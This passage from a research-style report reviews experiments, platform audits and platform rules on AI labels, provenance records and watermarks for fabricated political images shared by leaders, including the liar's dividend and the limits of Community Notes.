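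An argument and a picture persuade people in different ways. A reader can weigh the reasons for paying student-athletes without knowing who wrote them, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based text is credible whatever its source. A picture of an arrest persuades people because it seems to record what happened, so viewers lose that reason to believe it once they learn that AI made it.

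The experiments differ in other ways too. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages, so there was no falsehood for readers to discover through the AI label, whereas every image that Wittenberg and colleagues used was misleading. The label in the Gallegos experiment also called the AI model an expert. Few people had firm views on the four policies in that experiment, so any message could persuade them more easily.

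The difference may also lie in what the researchers measured, because a label can make people doubt a text without changing their support for what it promotes. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults a mock BBC article about a universal basic income. Half saw a notice at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy, but it did not significantly change their support for it.

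Many posts by leaders combine a picture with an argument. An AI label on the arrest photograph would have cast doubt on the tears but not on the accusation in the caption.

### Mistaking a process label for a verdict

Viewers often treat a label saying how an image was made as a judgment about whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people rated true and false claims illustrated with AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims shown with them, but it also made participants more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

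Both errors could occur with political posts. The AI notice on the Republicans' Schumer advertisement could lead viewers to doubt the words, although he really said them. A leader who posts genuine footage with a false caption would benefit from the opposite error, because the post would look trustworthy without an AI label.

The second error resembles the implied authenticity effect, in which labels on some images make people more likely to believe that unlabelled images are real. *Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) tested for this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants said whether the event in each image had taken place, from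 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

Both labels lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. After participants had seen a label, their ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. Most of that rise seems to have come from real photographs, whose ratings rose by 0.024. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not significant, but Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their study was too small to compare the two reliably.

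In that feed the labels helped more than they hurt, since greater belief in a real photograph is an improvement. For fakes, the balance depends on how many are labelled. If each label lowers belief in one fake by 0.091 and raises belief in every unlabelled fake by 0.011, the harm outweighs the benefit only when people see more than about eight unlabelled fakes for each labelled one. The ratio in American politics could be higher than that, since candidates hardly ever disclose AI images. But people who hardly ever see labels have little reason to infer anything from a missing one, so the increase in belief in unlabelled fakes would probably be smaller too.

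The researchers blurred the account names, so the experiment can't show what happens when one person posts both labelled and unlabelled images. A government office that labelled its cartoons could make its unlabelled photographs more convincing, including any it had altered without saying so.

### Warnings on Trump's own posts

The closest test of a label on a leader's post involved ordinary false statements rather than AI media. After the 2020 election, Twitter attached "disputed" tags to Donald Trump's claims of fraud. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,078 Americans rated the truth of four of these posts, with or without the tag. Of the participants, 290 had voted for Trump, 673 for Joe Biden and 115 for someone else or no one.

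Biden voters rejected the claims with or without the tag, so it could hardly lower their belief further. People who had backed neither candidate believed the claims slightly less when they saw the tag, though this effect was only marginally significant in the main analysis. Among Trump voters, the tag made no significant difference on average.

That average is informative even though there were few Trump voters. The effect sizes in the paper suggest a confidence interval from a fall in belief of roughly 0.12 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.3. The tag therefore probably reduced belief less among Trump voters than the labels on AI images did among Americans in general.

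Trump voters who knew a lot about politics rated the claims about a third of a standard deviation more truthful with the tag than without it, while those who knew little showed no significant change. Trump voters who had doubted that there was mass fraud also found the posts more truthful with the tag. The researchers had not predicted that the tag would backfire, and they urge caution about this finding because it rests on small subgroups. They are more confident that the tag became less effective as Trump voters' political knowledge increased.

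They could not determine why. Knowledgeable supporters may be better at finding arguments against a warning, may resent being told what to think, or may have strong existing beliefs that a one-line tag can't change. Bayes' rule also suggests that a supporter who considers a platform hostile to Trump might think it more likely to tag a post that is true and damaging to his opponents.

The "disputed" tag is a poor guide to how an AI label would perform. "Disputed" can imply that reasonable people disagree, and in other research it reduced belief in false headlines less than "rated false" did. People also already knew that the election result was in dispute, so the tag told them very little. An AI label on a realistic photograph would give many viewers specific factual information they didn't have, and a supporter could accept it without conceding that the leader is wrong about anything important.

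The experiment also can't show that Trump's name made the tag ineffective, because every post was his. To test that, researchers would have to put the same tag on the same claim from an ordinary account. If the tag worked there but failed on Trump's post, his endorsement would be the likely reason. If it failed on both, the explanation would be that Trump voters already held firm beliefs about the election.

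### Do people remember labels better if they dislike the speaker?

A study of AI-fabricated videos suggests that labels might work best on a politician's opponents. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people 51 short clips of Biden, each captioned as either an "actual video" or a "deepfake". Participants later read the statements from the clips and tried to recall each one's label. They were right about 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos.

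Tenhundfeld and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people examine a message more carefully when they distrust its source, but their evidence for a link with disliking Biden is weak. Opinion of him had no significant effect on recall in the main analysis (p = 0.061) or on how well participants distinguished the two kinds of video. The link was significant only in an analysis that selected the best predictors of deepfake recall from a long list, a method that tends to turn up some relationships by chance.

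The study had no unlabelled clips, so it can't show how much the labels helped. It also tested whether people remembered the labels, and someone can remember a deepfake label without having believed it. Most importantly, Biden appeared in the videos but did not share them. If the pattern is real and also applies to sharers, a label on a leader's post would make the strongest impression on his opponents, who are already the least likely to believe him.

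### Candidates who disclose AI may pay for it

Several American states require a disclaimer on some political ads that use AI. Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested how these disclaimers affect viewers' opinions of the candidates. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, a thousand people watched ads from fictional candidates, some with a disclaimer and some without. One disclaimer used Michigan's wording, which states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows something that did not occur. The other used Florida's, which mentions generative AI but not manipulation.

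The disclaimers made viewers rate the candidate behind the ad as less trustworthy and less appealing. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen explained that ratings fell when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or had no clear party. Viewers already rated candidates from the other party so low that the ratings had little room to fall. The effects were small, partly because many people didn't notice the disclaimer.

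Disclaimers had a less expected effect on attack ads, lowering viewers' opinion of the attacker without improving their opinion of the target. Viewers who saw no disclaimer rated the two about equally. Warnings about a deepfake confession similarly failed to undo its harm, as it still influenced judgments of guilt.

Disclaimers can also hurt candidates who have done nothing deceptive. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. Its researchers made two versions of a mock mayoral ad with the same script, one ordinary and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Approval of the message fell sharply when a disclaimer appeared on screen, even on the version that contained no AI. Viewers distrusted the ad more when the disclaimer was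 in large type, and often missed it when the type was small.

Political consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers are harmful, but the result agrees with the New York experiment. The result also means that a viewer's distrust of an ad doesn't reliably indicate whether the ad is deceptive. In an interview with Jackson (2026), Brennen argued that rules should target deception, whether a campaign deceives with AI, Photoshop or an actor.

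These penalties give campaigns a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Suppose a disclaimer lowers a candidate's support by two points, while support would fall by five if a journalist exposed undisclosed AI use. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, hiding the AI lowers support by half a point on average, so the candidate does better by not disclosing it. Disclosure is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 40%.

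Even exposure may do little harm to a party leader. Jungherr and colleagues found no significant loss of support for parties whose candidates used deepfakes. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect that disclosure might still become more common if candidates want to pre-empt enforcement or avoid a backlash. That would require larger penalties than voters have imposed so far.

The incentive also affects which posts get a label. A notice on an obvious fantasy like the jet video would do Trump almost no harm, but one on the arrest photograph would have defeated the purpose of adding realistic tears. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that most large platforms rely on uploaders to declare realistic AI content. Voluntary labels will therefore tend to appear on the posts that need them least.

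### A label may correct a belief without reducing tolerance

The evidence on labels and the evidence on tolerance support the following inference about a leader's post:

1. An AI label tells viewers how someone made an image or video.
2. Viewers who thought it was genuine learn something that conflicts with this belief, and on average they believe it less.
3. Viewers who already knew it was fake learn nothing new about it.
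4. If they excused the leader anyway, they did so despite knowing what the label says.
5. The label therefore gives them no new reason to object, and their tolerance should stay about the same.

In an invented poll of 100 supporters who see an altered photograph from their leader, 40 think it is genuine and 60 know it is fake. Of those 60, 45 excuse the post and 15 object. A label then convinces 20 of the 40 believers that the picture is fake, which halves the number who believe it. If three-quarters of those 20 also excuse the post, the number who object rises only from 15 to 20, while the number who knowingly excuse a fake rises from 45 to 60.

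In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the content without significantly reducing willingness to share it. This is the best experimental support for the inference, but willingness to share is only a rough measure of tolerance. Someone might share a fake to mock it, or decline to share one but see nothing wrong with a leader doing so. The experiments did not ask what participants thought of the person who had posted the image.

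In the New York experiment, a disclaimer made people think less of a candidate from their own party. Most of those viewers had no other way of knowing that the ad used AI, so they learned this from the disclaimer. They also knew nothing else about the candidate, who was fictional. This penalty does not necessarily contradict the inference, because a supporter who has followed a president for ten years and recognises his video as AI already knows how it was made and much more about him.

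A harm label could affect even people who already know that an image is fake, because it implies that someone considers the post misleading and so conveys disapproval as well as information. That disapproval might remind supporters of a rule they accept or make them worry about what others will think. This would fit the finding that the "Manipulated" label reduced sharing while the AI-generated label did not, although the "Manipulated" label also reduced belief more.

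A label that the leader adds himself could instead increase tolerance, because an openly acknowledged fake is more honest than a hidden one. Political consultants judge AI ads this way. FiftyPlusOne reported that 20% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make a whole ad with AI without disclosing it, while 68% thought it ethical with disclosure. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 11% and 56%. Consultants have professional reasons to approve of AI ads, but a leader's supporters could easily reason the same way.

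An experiment could show that the inference is wrong. Researchers would show supporters several of their leader's posts and record which ones they recognised as AI-made. A few weeks later, they would show each supporter a post that the supporter had recognised, randomly assigning whether it carried a label, and ask whether the leader was right to share it. If the label clearly reduced tolerance among these people, it must be doing more than telling them that the post was AI-made. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in tolerance from 75% to 70%, the study would need about 1,250 supporters in each group. It should test process labels, harm labels and labels added by the leader separately, since their effects might cancel out.

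The evidence that labels correct supporters' beliefs comes from images that no leader had endorsed, so the claim still needs to be tested on images a leader has shared. Researchers could put an AI label on a realistic fake that supporters had not seen before, and show it as either the leader's post or a stranger's. If the label reduced belief in the stranger's post but not in the leader's, the leader's endorsement would have prevented the label from correcting beliefs, which is what labels do best elsewhere.

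## Can provenance records settle what is real when leaders dispute it?

A leader can also call genuine footage fake. In September 2025, a video appeared to show someone tossing a small black bag and a long white object out of a White House window. White House staff told reporters that the person was a contractor doing maintenance, which seemed to confirm that the video was real. Hours later, according to Newsday, Trump said it had "got to be fake" because the windows were heavy and sealed shut. He blamed AI, then added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

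A politician may benefit from falsely calling genuine evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. An AI label can't refute the false claim, because genuine footage has no AI-generated content to label. A provenance record might refute it by showing that a camera recorded the footage.

### Does calling genuine evidence fake work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Both parties had condemned the remarks of one of the four, Todd Akin (*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, by the same researchers, 2024).

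In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented reply that called the evidence false and either cast doubt on information in general ("you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there") or blamed the politician's opponents. Two of these experiments compared written reports of the scandals with video. The table shows how much each reply changed support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

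| Evidence of the scandal | General doubt | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | not significant | not significant |
| Video, November 2022 | not significant | +0.14 |

Both replies worked against written reports. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of readers who saw no reply rejected the idea of supporting the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one. Only one of four tests found that the replies helped against video. That test took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger, and by then 92% of participants had heard of deepfakes, up from 78%. Wording may also explain part of the gap between text and video, because the politician only had to deny a written report, but after a video he had to claim that someone had made a deepfake.

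Party loyalty mattered less than one might expect. When a politician blamed opponents for a scandal reported in writing, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party, although people in the other party mostly moved from strong to milder opposition.

It is less clear whether people believed the replies. When researchers asked in one experiment whether the politician "really said" the words in a written report, 44% of people who had seen no reply thought so, compared with about 36% of those who had seen one. The earlier experiments used vaguer questions and found no significant change in belief, even where support rose. Some participants may have believed the report but liked the politician for fighting back.

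The remaining experiment compared politicians' replies to written reports of scandals. Claiming that the story was misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. The advantage over apologising may therefore come from denying the story at all, which politicians could do long before AI. Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* also reports a supplementary test in which a statement debunking the politician's claim effectively eliminated the advantage.

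In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it premature to conclude that video is safe. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring their speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. One clip showed a Texas Republican and the other a Connecticut Democrat. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

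People who read the deepfake claim rated the Texan's leadership ability at 4.39 on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.97 among those who read the apology. For the Connecticut politician, the scores were 4.07 and 3.01. The claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. Even when the Texan apologized and accepted that the footage was real, viewers were on average undecided about whether it had been manipulated.

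The difference in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, ten times the gap in support between a claim of misinformation and an apology in the American experiment. The kind of scandal may be one reason, since a politician who apologises for being drunk at work admits to a failing that bears more directly on leadership ability than an offensive remark does. The German participants also had no party loyalty at stake. No politician in the German experiment stayed silent, so it can't show whether the deepfake claim helped or the apology hurt.

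The two studies are therefore compatible. A politician caught on video may do better by calling the video a deepfake than by apologising, but no better than by saying nothing. In the German experiment, the belief that the video was manipulated seems to explain only part of the benefit. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that it accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage. They measured that belief with a single question, so its true share could be larger.

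Both studies predate today's AI video, and the false claim may be more plausible now. In the more recent experiment on political images, people rejected more than a third of the authentic images without any politician prompting them.

Outside the laboratory, a false deepfake claim can persuade almost no one. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, though investigations found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* analyses 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% expressed trust. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce such a conversation, with its inside jokes and overlapping voices. By comparison, 9.4% of 106 comments on an AI-fabricated recording of the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, trusted it. These commenters do not represent the public, and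 some dismissed Ardol as too unimportant for anyone to fake.

A similar claim was more successful when people had reason to want it to be true. Supporters of the Sudanese army spread a rumour that the rival commander known as Hemedti was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had since seen a video of him, and only 52.6% believed it was real. The rest disbelieved it or were unsure.

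### How provenance records work

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its records are known as Content Credentials. A complete record builds up in three stages:

1. **Capture.** A camera that supports the standard takes a picture and computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. It stores the hash with details such as the device and time, and signs them with a secret digital key. An AI image generator can sign a similar record showing that it made the picture.
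2. **Editing.** A program that supports the standard adds an entry listing the changes, links it to the earlier record, and signs the result with its own key.
3. **Display.** A platform or checking tool recomputes the hash and verifies the signatures. If everything matches, it can show viewers the file's history.

A watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID makes tiny, invisible changes to an image as an AI tool generates it, and a matching detector can find them. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) detected SynthID in files from OpenAI and Runway as well as Google. Because the mark doesn't depend on metadata, it can survive when someone posts a file online. In *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), Lead Stories used OpenAI's public checking tool to find a watermark in a video that had appeared on X.

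Neither method shows whether a post is honest. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) points out that C2PA's signed statements help verify where a file came from but do not establish that its content is accurate. A camera would also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen playing an AI video.

| Result of a check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record from a camera | That camera signed the file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the scene was staged or the caption is false |
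| Valid record listing AI edits | The program that signed the record reported those edits | Whether the edits mislead viewers |
| SynthID watermark | A tool that uses SynthID probably made or altered the image | What the tool changed, and who used it |
| No record or watermark | Very little | Whether the image is genuine |

A missing mark is weak evidence because marks are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't preserve the original file's metadata, and further manipulation can make a watermark undetectable. Some AI tools never add a hidden mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found only a visible watermark, which anyone could crop out, on files from the video company Luma. Public checking tools are also incomplete and unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

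These gaps matter more when a leader denies genuine footage than when he shares a fake. One surviving AI mark can expose a fake, but proving that footage is genuine requires a record from the moment of capture. Many recordings that embarrass politicians are old, leaked or secretly made. The person who made one may not have had a camera that signs files, or may have removed the metadata to avoid being identified. Ardol's critics had no such record, so they had to rely on how the recording sounded and what they knew of him.

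### Checking the arrest photograph

A watermark check can create confusion about an image, as it did with the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. The Intercept ran the photograph through Google's SynthID checker, which at first indicated that someone had altered it with Google's AI tools. Further tests at Google's request gave inconsistent results, and one classified the image as authentic. A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy but did not answer repeated questions about it. The Intercept then revised its article and headline.

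If the first result was right, the later test missed a watermark. If the first result was a false alarm, someone may still have used another company's tool or ordinary editing software to make or alter the picture. The word "authentic" was wrong in either case, because failing to find Google's watermark doesn't show that a picture is a true record of an event.

Kristi Noem's earlier post of the original photograph showed which version was real, which the checks could not do. Without the original, the White House could have cited the later test as proof that its version was genuine. A signed record from the camera would also have shown that Noem's version came first, but only if somebody had kept and published that file.

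### How often platforms identify AI content

Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for embedded marks to identify AI content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Auditors have tested such claims by uploading AI images and videos and checking whether the platforms labelled them. In the first of these tests, in October 2025, Indicator found that five platforms correctly labelled only 169 of 516 posts.

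The table compares two later audits. The March figures come from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, and the September ones from Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
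| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | roughly half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Labelling has probably improved, but the audits are not directly comparable. Indicator used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used 17 files from ten tools. Results for the same company also varied. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* noted that YouTube correctly labelled all the OpenAI content in March but missed the one OpenAI video that the researchers uploaded in September.

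The four platforms in the September test labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable marks when the researchers uploaded them, so missing marks can't explain most of the failures. When the researchers then downloaded what they could from the platforms, most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools still worked. Someone who saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another may therefore pass on a watermark but no history of how the picture was made.

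These tests were easy because nobody tried to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 ordinary posts that they found by searching for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, which they defined as realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label.

Viewers could therefore infer very little from a missing label. About 11% of all the posts were deepfakes, compared with about 8% of the unlabelled posts. The true shares could be higher, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

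Viewers may not see a label even when a post has one. In a larger sample of 10,722 posts, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which a viewer has to open. All the labels on TikTok and X were directly visible, but X, where the White House posted the arrest photograph, labelled the smallest share of uploads. None of the audits examined leaders' accounts separately, so they can't show whether platforms treat a president's posts differently.

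### Would a fuller record help viewers?

LeeYouk tested a more detailed approach with a mock social media feed that showed how creators had used AI. Fifteen viewers browsed nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Three of the images were entirely AI-generated, three partly AI-altered and three original. Viewers could click on a credit to see details such as the tools and prompts used, the creator's purpose and the altered areas, and they could blur those areas.

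Viewers often approved of the disclosure but still distrusted the picture. Of 135 ratings, 26 combined high comfort with the disclosure and low trust in the image's authenticity, and ten of the 15 viewers gave at least one of these. For an AI image of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.53 out of 5 and trust averaged 1.73. This is sensible, because a good explanation of how someone made a fake is no reason to think it real. But LeeYouk had no comparison group that saw the same posts without credits, so the study can't show how much the credits changed viewers' judgments.

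A separate group of 15 people filled in credits for three images each, and their entries were often wrong. For an entirely AI-generated image of an airstrike, only nine chose the category for simulated scenes, and one chose "audio cleanup" for a still image. For another picture, three people linked to chat logs, all of which belonged to different images. None of them had a reason to mislead viewers. If a leader's staff filled in such a record, a digital signature could prove who signed it but not that it was accurate.

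The feed also included a detector that looks for signs of AI in the image itself and needs no embedded mark. In tests beforehand, it caught 73 of 100 fully generated images but only 35 of 100 photographs partly altered with AI. The arrest photograph was also partly altered, so such a detector would be a poor substitute for a missing record.

### Disputes that no record can settle

A provenance record is evidence about one file, so a leader can avoid having a claim checked against it by not naming a file. After riots in France in October 2026, Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026) observed in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he did not identify the images. Some may well have been fake, but his claim could also make people doubt genuine footage, and checking a particular video could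 not refute it.

A leader can also attack the source of the record. Schiff and colleagues note that marks and labels help only if people understand them and trust the companies that provide them. A supporter who already distrusts a platform's warning tags may distrust a Google watermark too. Inconsistent results like those for the arrest photograph would give him a better reason to doubt it.

If the record were complete and everyone accepted it, though, it could show that the White House account had posted an AI-altered file, and perhaps that staff had altered it instead of copying it from a stranger. That would help a court or a journalist establish who was responsible. It would also make it harder for a leader to deny involvement, as Trump did with the picture of himself as pope.

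A supporter who already excuses an altered picture as a meme can accept its full provenance record and still not mind. Like a label that a leader adds himself, a record that discloses the changes might even increase tolerance. One viewer in LeeYouk's study appreciated that a creator "at least admitted it". But the study used fictional posts from creators whom viewers had no political reason to defend. No experiment appears to have tested how supporters judge a leader after seeing a full record of how his office altered a picture.

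## What do platform rules and laws require when a leader shares a fabrication?

Proof that a leader's office altered a picture has no effect unless a rule sets a consequence. Platforms and legislatures have written many such rules, but nearly all of them target deception, so they mostly don't cover fakes that supporters recognise and excuse.

### Rules on four platforms

X, Meta, YouTube and TikTok all restrict some AI media. X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans certain deceptive media but does not generally require users to label AI content. Meta and YouTube rely mainly on uploaders to disclose AI use (Meta, 2026; YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*). TikTok requires labels and bans some AI content even when it is labeled, according to the guidelines in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, from the platform-terms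 archive ConductAtlas, shows the same core rule in TikTok's version of September 24, 2026.

| Platform | What uploaders must label | What can lead to penalties | Politicians | Satire and fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | No general requirement | Deceptive media that could cause widespread confusion or serious harm | Posts that break a rule may stay up behind a notice | Allowed if not deceptive |
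| Meta | Photorealistic video and realistic audio | Failure to disclose | Users can add notes to their posts | No disclosure needed for unrealistic video |
| YouTube | Realistic AI content, and AI music | Repeated failure to disclose | No exemption in the disclosure rule | No disclosure needed for unrealistic video |
| TikTok | Realistic people or scenes | Failure to label, or misleading content on matters of public importance | Same content rules, but temporary limits for repeated lesser violations | Spoofs and memes allowed |

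These rules would do little about Trump's jet video. X lets users share manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways", TikTok allows spoofs, and YouTube's examples of exempt content include someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. YouTube does specifically tell creators to disclose videos that make it look as if a real person has been arrested, which would cover the fake arrest of Barack Obama. But disclosure does not limit a video's audience, so supporters who already knew the arrest was fake could watch and share it as before.

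Meta requires people to disclose realistic fabricated video and audio, but its rule does not mention still images, such as the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. Meta labels images when it detects that an AI tool made them. If it failed to detect AI use in the photograph, someone could post it on Facebook unlabelled without breaking the disclosure rule. TikTok's stricter rules prohibit misleading AI content that degrades a public figure or links one to criminal behaviour, and any use of a private person's likeness without consent. The photograph would probably break these rules whether Levy Armstrong counts as a public figure or a private person.

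The outcome is harder to predict on X, where the White House posted the photograph. To find a violation, X would have to decide that the White House had shared the picture as authentic, that the alteration fundamentally changed its meaning, and that it could cause widespread confusion, affect public safety or do serious harm. White House staff could reply that the picture was a meme, although it wasn't labeled as one in the caption.

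Even if X found a violation, it might leave the post up. Under its public-interest exception, X can put a rule-breaking post by an official, candidate or party behind a notice that users click through. It also limits likes and reposts and stops recommending the post. Senior staff decide each case, weighing the possible harm against the value of letting the public see what the official said. X's guidance on how likely it is to make exceptions covers nine kinds of violation, but not manipulated media.

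X's position on labels has also changed. Twitter's older *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* provided for labelling misleading media as well as removing it, but X's current list of penalties does not include such a label. Users still noticed a "manipulated media" tag on some posts in November 2025, according to MEXC's *X introduces new 'manipulated media' label to flag doctored images and videos* (2025).

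In March 2026, X said it would temporarily stop paying accounts that shared AI-generated war footage without a label (404 Media, *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage*). This may deter people who post fakes for money, but a president who posts them for political reasons would lose little from the policy.

Meta's decisions get some outside review from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds. The Board can overturn decisions on individual posts and recommend changes to Meta's rules. In February 2024 it ruled on a genuine clip of Joe Biden that someone had edited to make it look as if he touched his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The Board agreed that the clip could stay up, but criticised Meta's manipulated-media rule as too narrow because it covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said.

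The Board recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it, and putting the same label on every identical copy. Meta began labelling a wider range of content that May, according to its *Labeling AI Content*. Labelling copies matters when a leader posts a video on a platform that has no such rule, because other users will repost it on other platforms.

The Oversight Board (2026) later found Meta's methods for labelling AI video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough", particularly during a crisis. The methods relied too heavily on uploaders to disclose their use of AI and on staff to refer posts to a specialist team, which staff rarely did. Some Board members also wanted Meta to demote high-risk AI content or stop recommending it. Demotion would reduce how many people a fake could mislead. It is also one of the few platform measures that would limit the spread of a fake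 whose viewers don't care that it is false.

### Corrections written by users

X users attached a Community Note to the White House's post, pointing out that the photograph was altered. Volunteers write and rate these notes, and X publishes one only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta's earlier professional fact-checking programme exempted politicians, but it now uses a system similar to X's in the United States, and users can submit notes on politicians' posts.

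The arrest photograph was a good candidate for a note because Kristi Noem had already posted the original, so anyone could compare the two pictures, whatever they thought of the protest. Contributors would have found it much harder to agree on a note about whether Levy Armstrong had "orchestrated" riots. Because notes require agreement, they are better suited to correcting authenticity belief than claim belief. Like a label, a note is unlikely to reduce tolerance.

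Notes often arrive too late to prevent most of the sharing. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts of a post on X by about 46%, but cut reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, because many people had shared it before the note appeared. This delay may matter even more when a president posts, since he can reach millions of followers without waiting for others to share the post.

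People from both parties seem fairly receptive to community notes. In an experiment with 1,810 Americans, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that participants across the political spectrum trusted notes more than simple warnings that a post was misleading, apparently because the notes included an explanation (*Community notes increase trust in social media fact-checking*). The experiment did not test notes on posts from a leader the participants supported.

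Community Notes also does not guarantee each party the same number of corrections. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that notes flagged Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats' (*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*). A fair system would produce this result if Republicans shared more misleading posts, but a Republican who distrusts X's contributors could see it as proof of bias.

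### A platform tied to the president

Trump posts mainly on Truth Social, which belongs to Trump Media, a company he founded. Time reported in 2021 that the platform's launch terms prohibited users from acting to "trick, defraud or mislead" one another. A realistic fake presented as genuine seems to break that rule. But to enforce it against Trump, the company would have to penalise its founder, whose posts bring people to the platform.

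Trump Media's business depends on Trump's ability to post freely. In October 2026, interim chief executive Kevin McGurn called the company's systems "uncancellable technology" and mentioned that other platforms had removed the president (Trump Media, *Sara Fischer and Kevin McGurn Interview Transcript*, 2026). The interviewer also asked about the Truth API, an announced service that would give customers such as trading firms access to posts by Trump and others about 50 milliseconds early. Deleting one of Trump's posts would withdraw part of what the company sells.

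Truth Social does moderate other users' posts. *Truth Can't Handle the Truth*, a report by Hunt-Majer for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that the platform had blocked posts about abortion and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and that its terms were more restrictive than those of any other major platform. The report is several years old, but it shows that a platform that promises free expression can still remove users' posts.

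Truth Social's ownership is about to change, but the change probably won't make the platform independent. Trump Media (2026) has scheduled a shareholder vote for December 14 on a merger with TAE, a fusion energy company. The merger would leave Trump Media's current shareholders with about half of the combined business. The two companies had considered making Truth Social a separate listed company but dropped the plan in June, according to The News International's *Trump Media drops Truth Social spin-off plan amid TAE fusion merger* (2026).

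In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It also protects users who pass on material that somebody else created. A leader who reposts a stranger's defamatory fake may therefore have a defence that the stranger lacks, even though the leader's post reaches far more people.

### What American law covers

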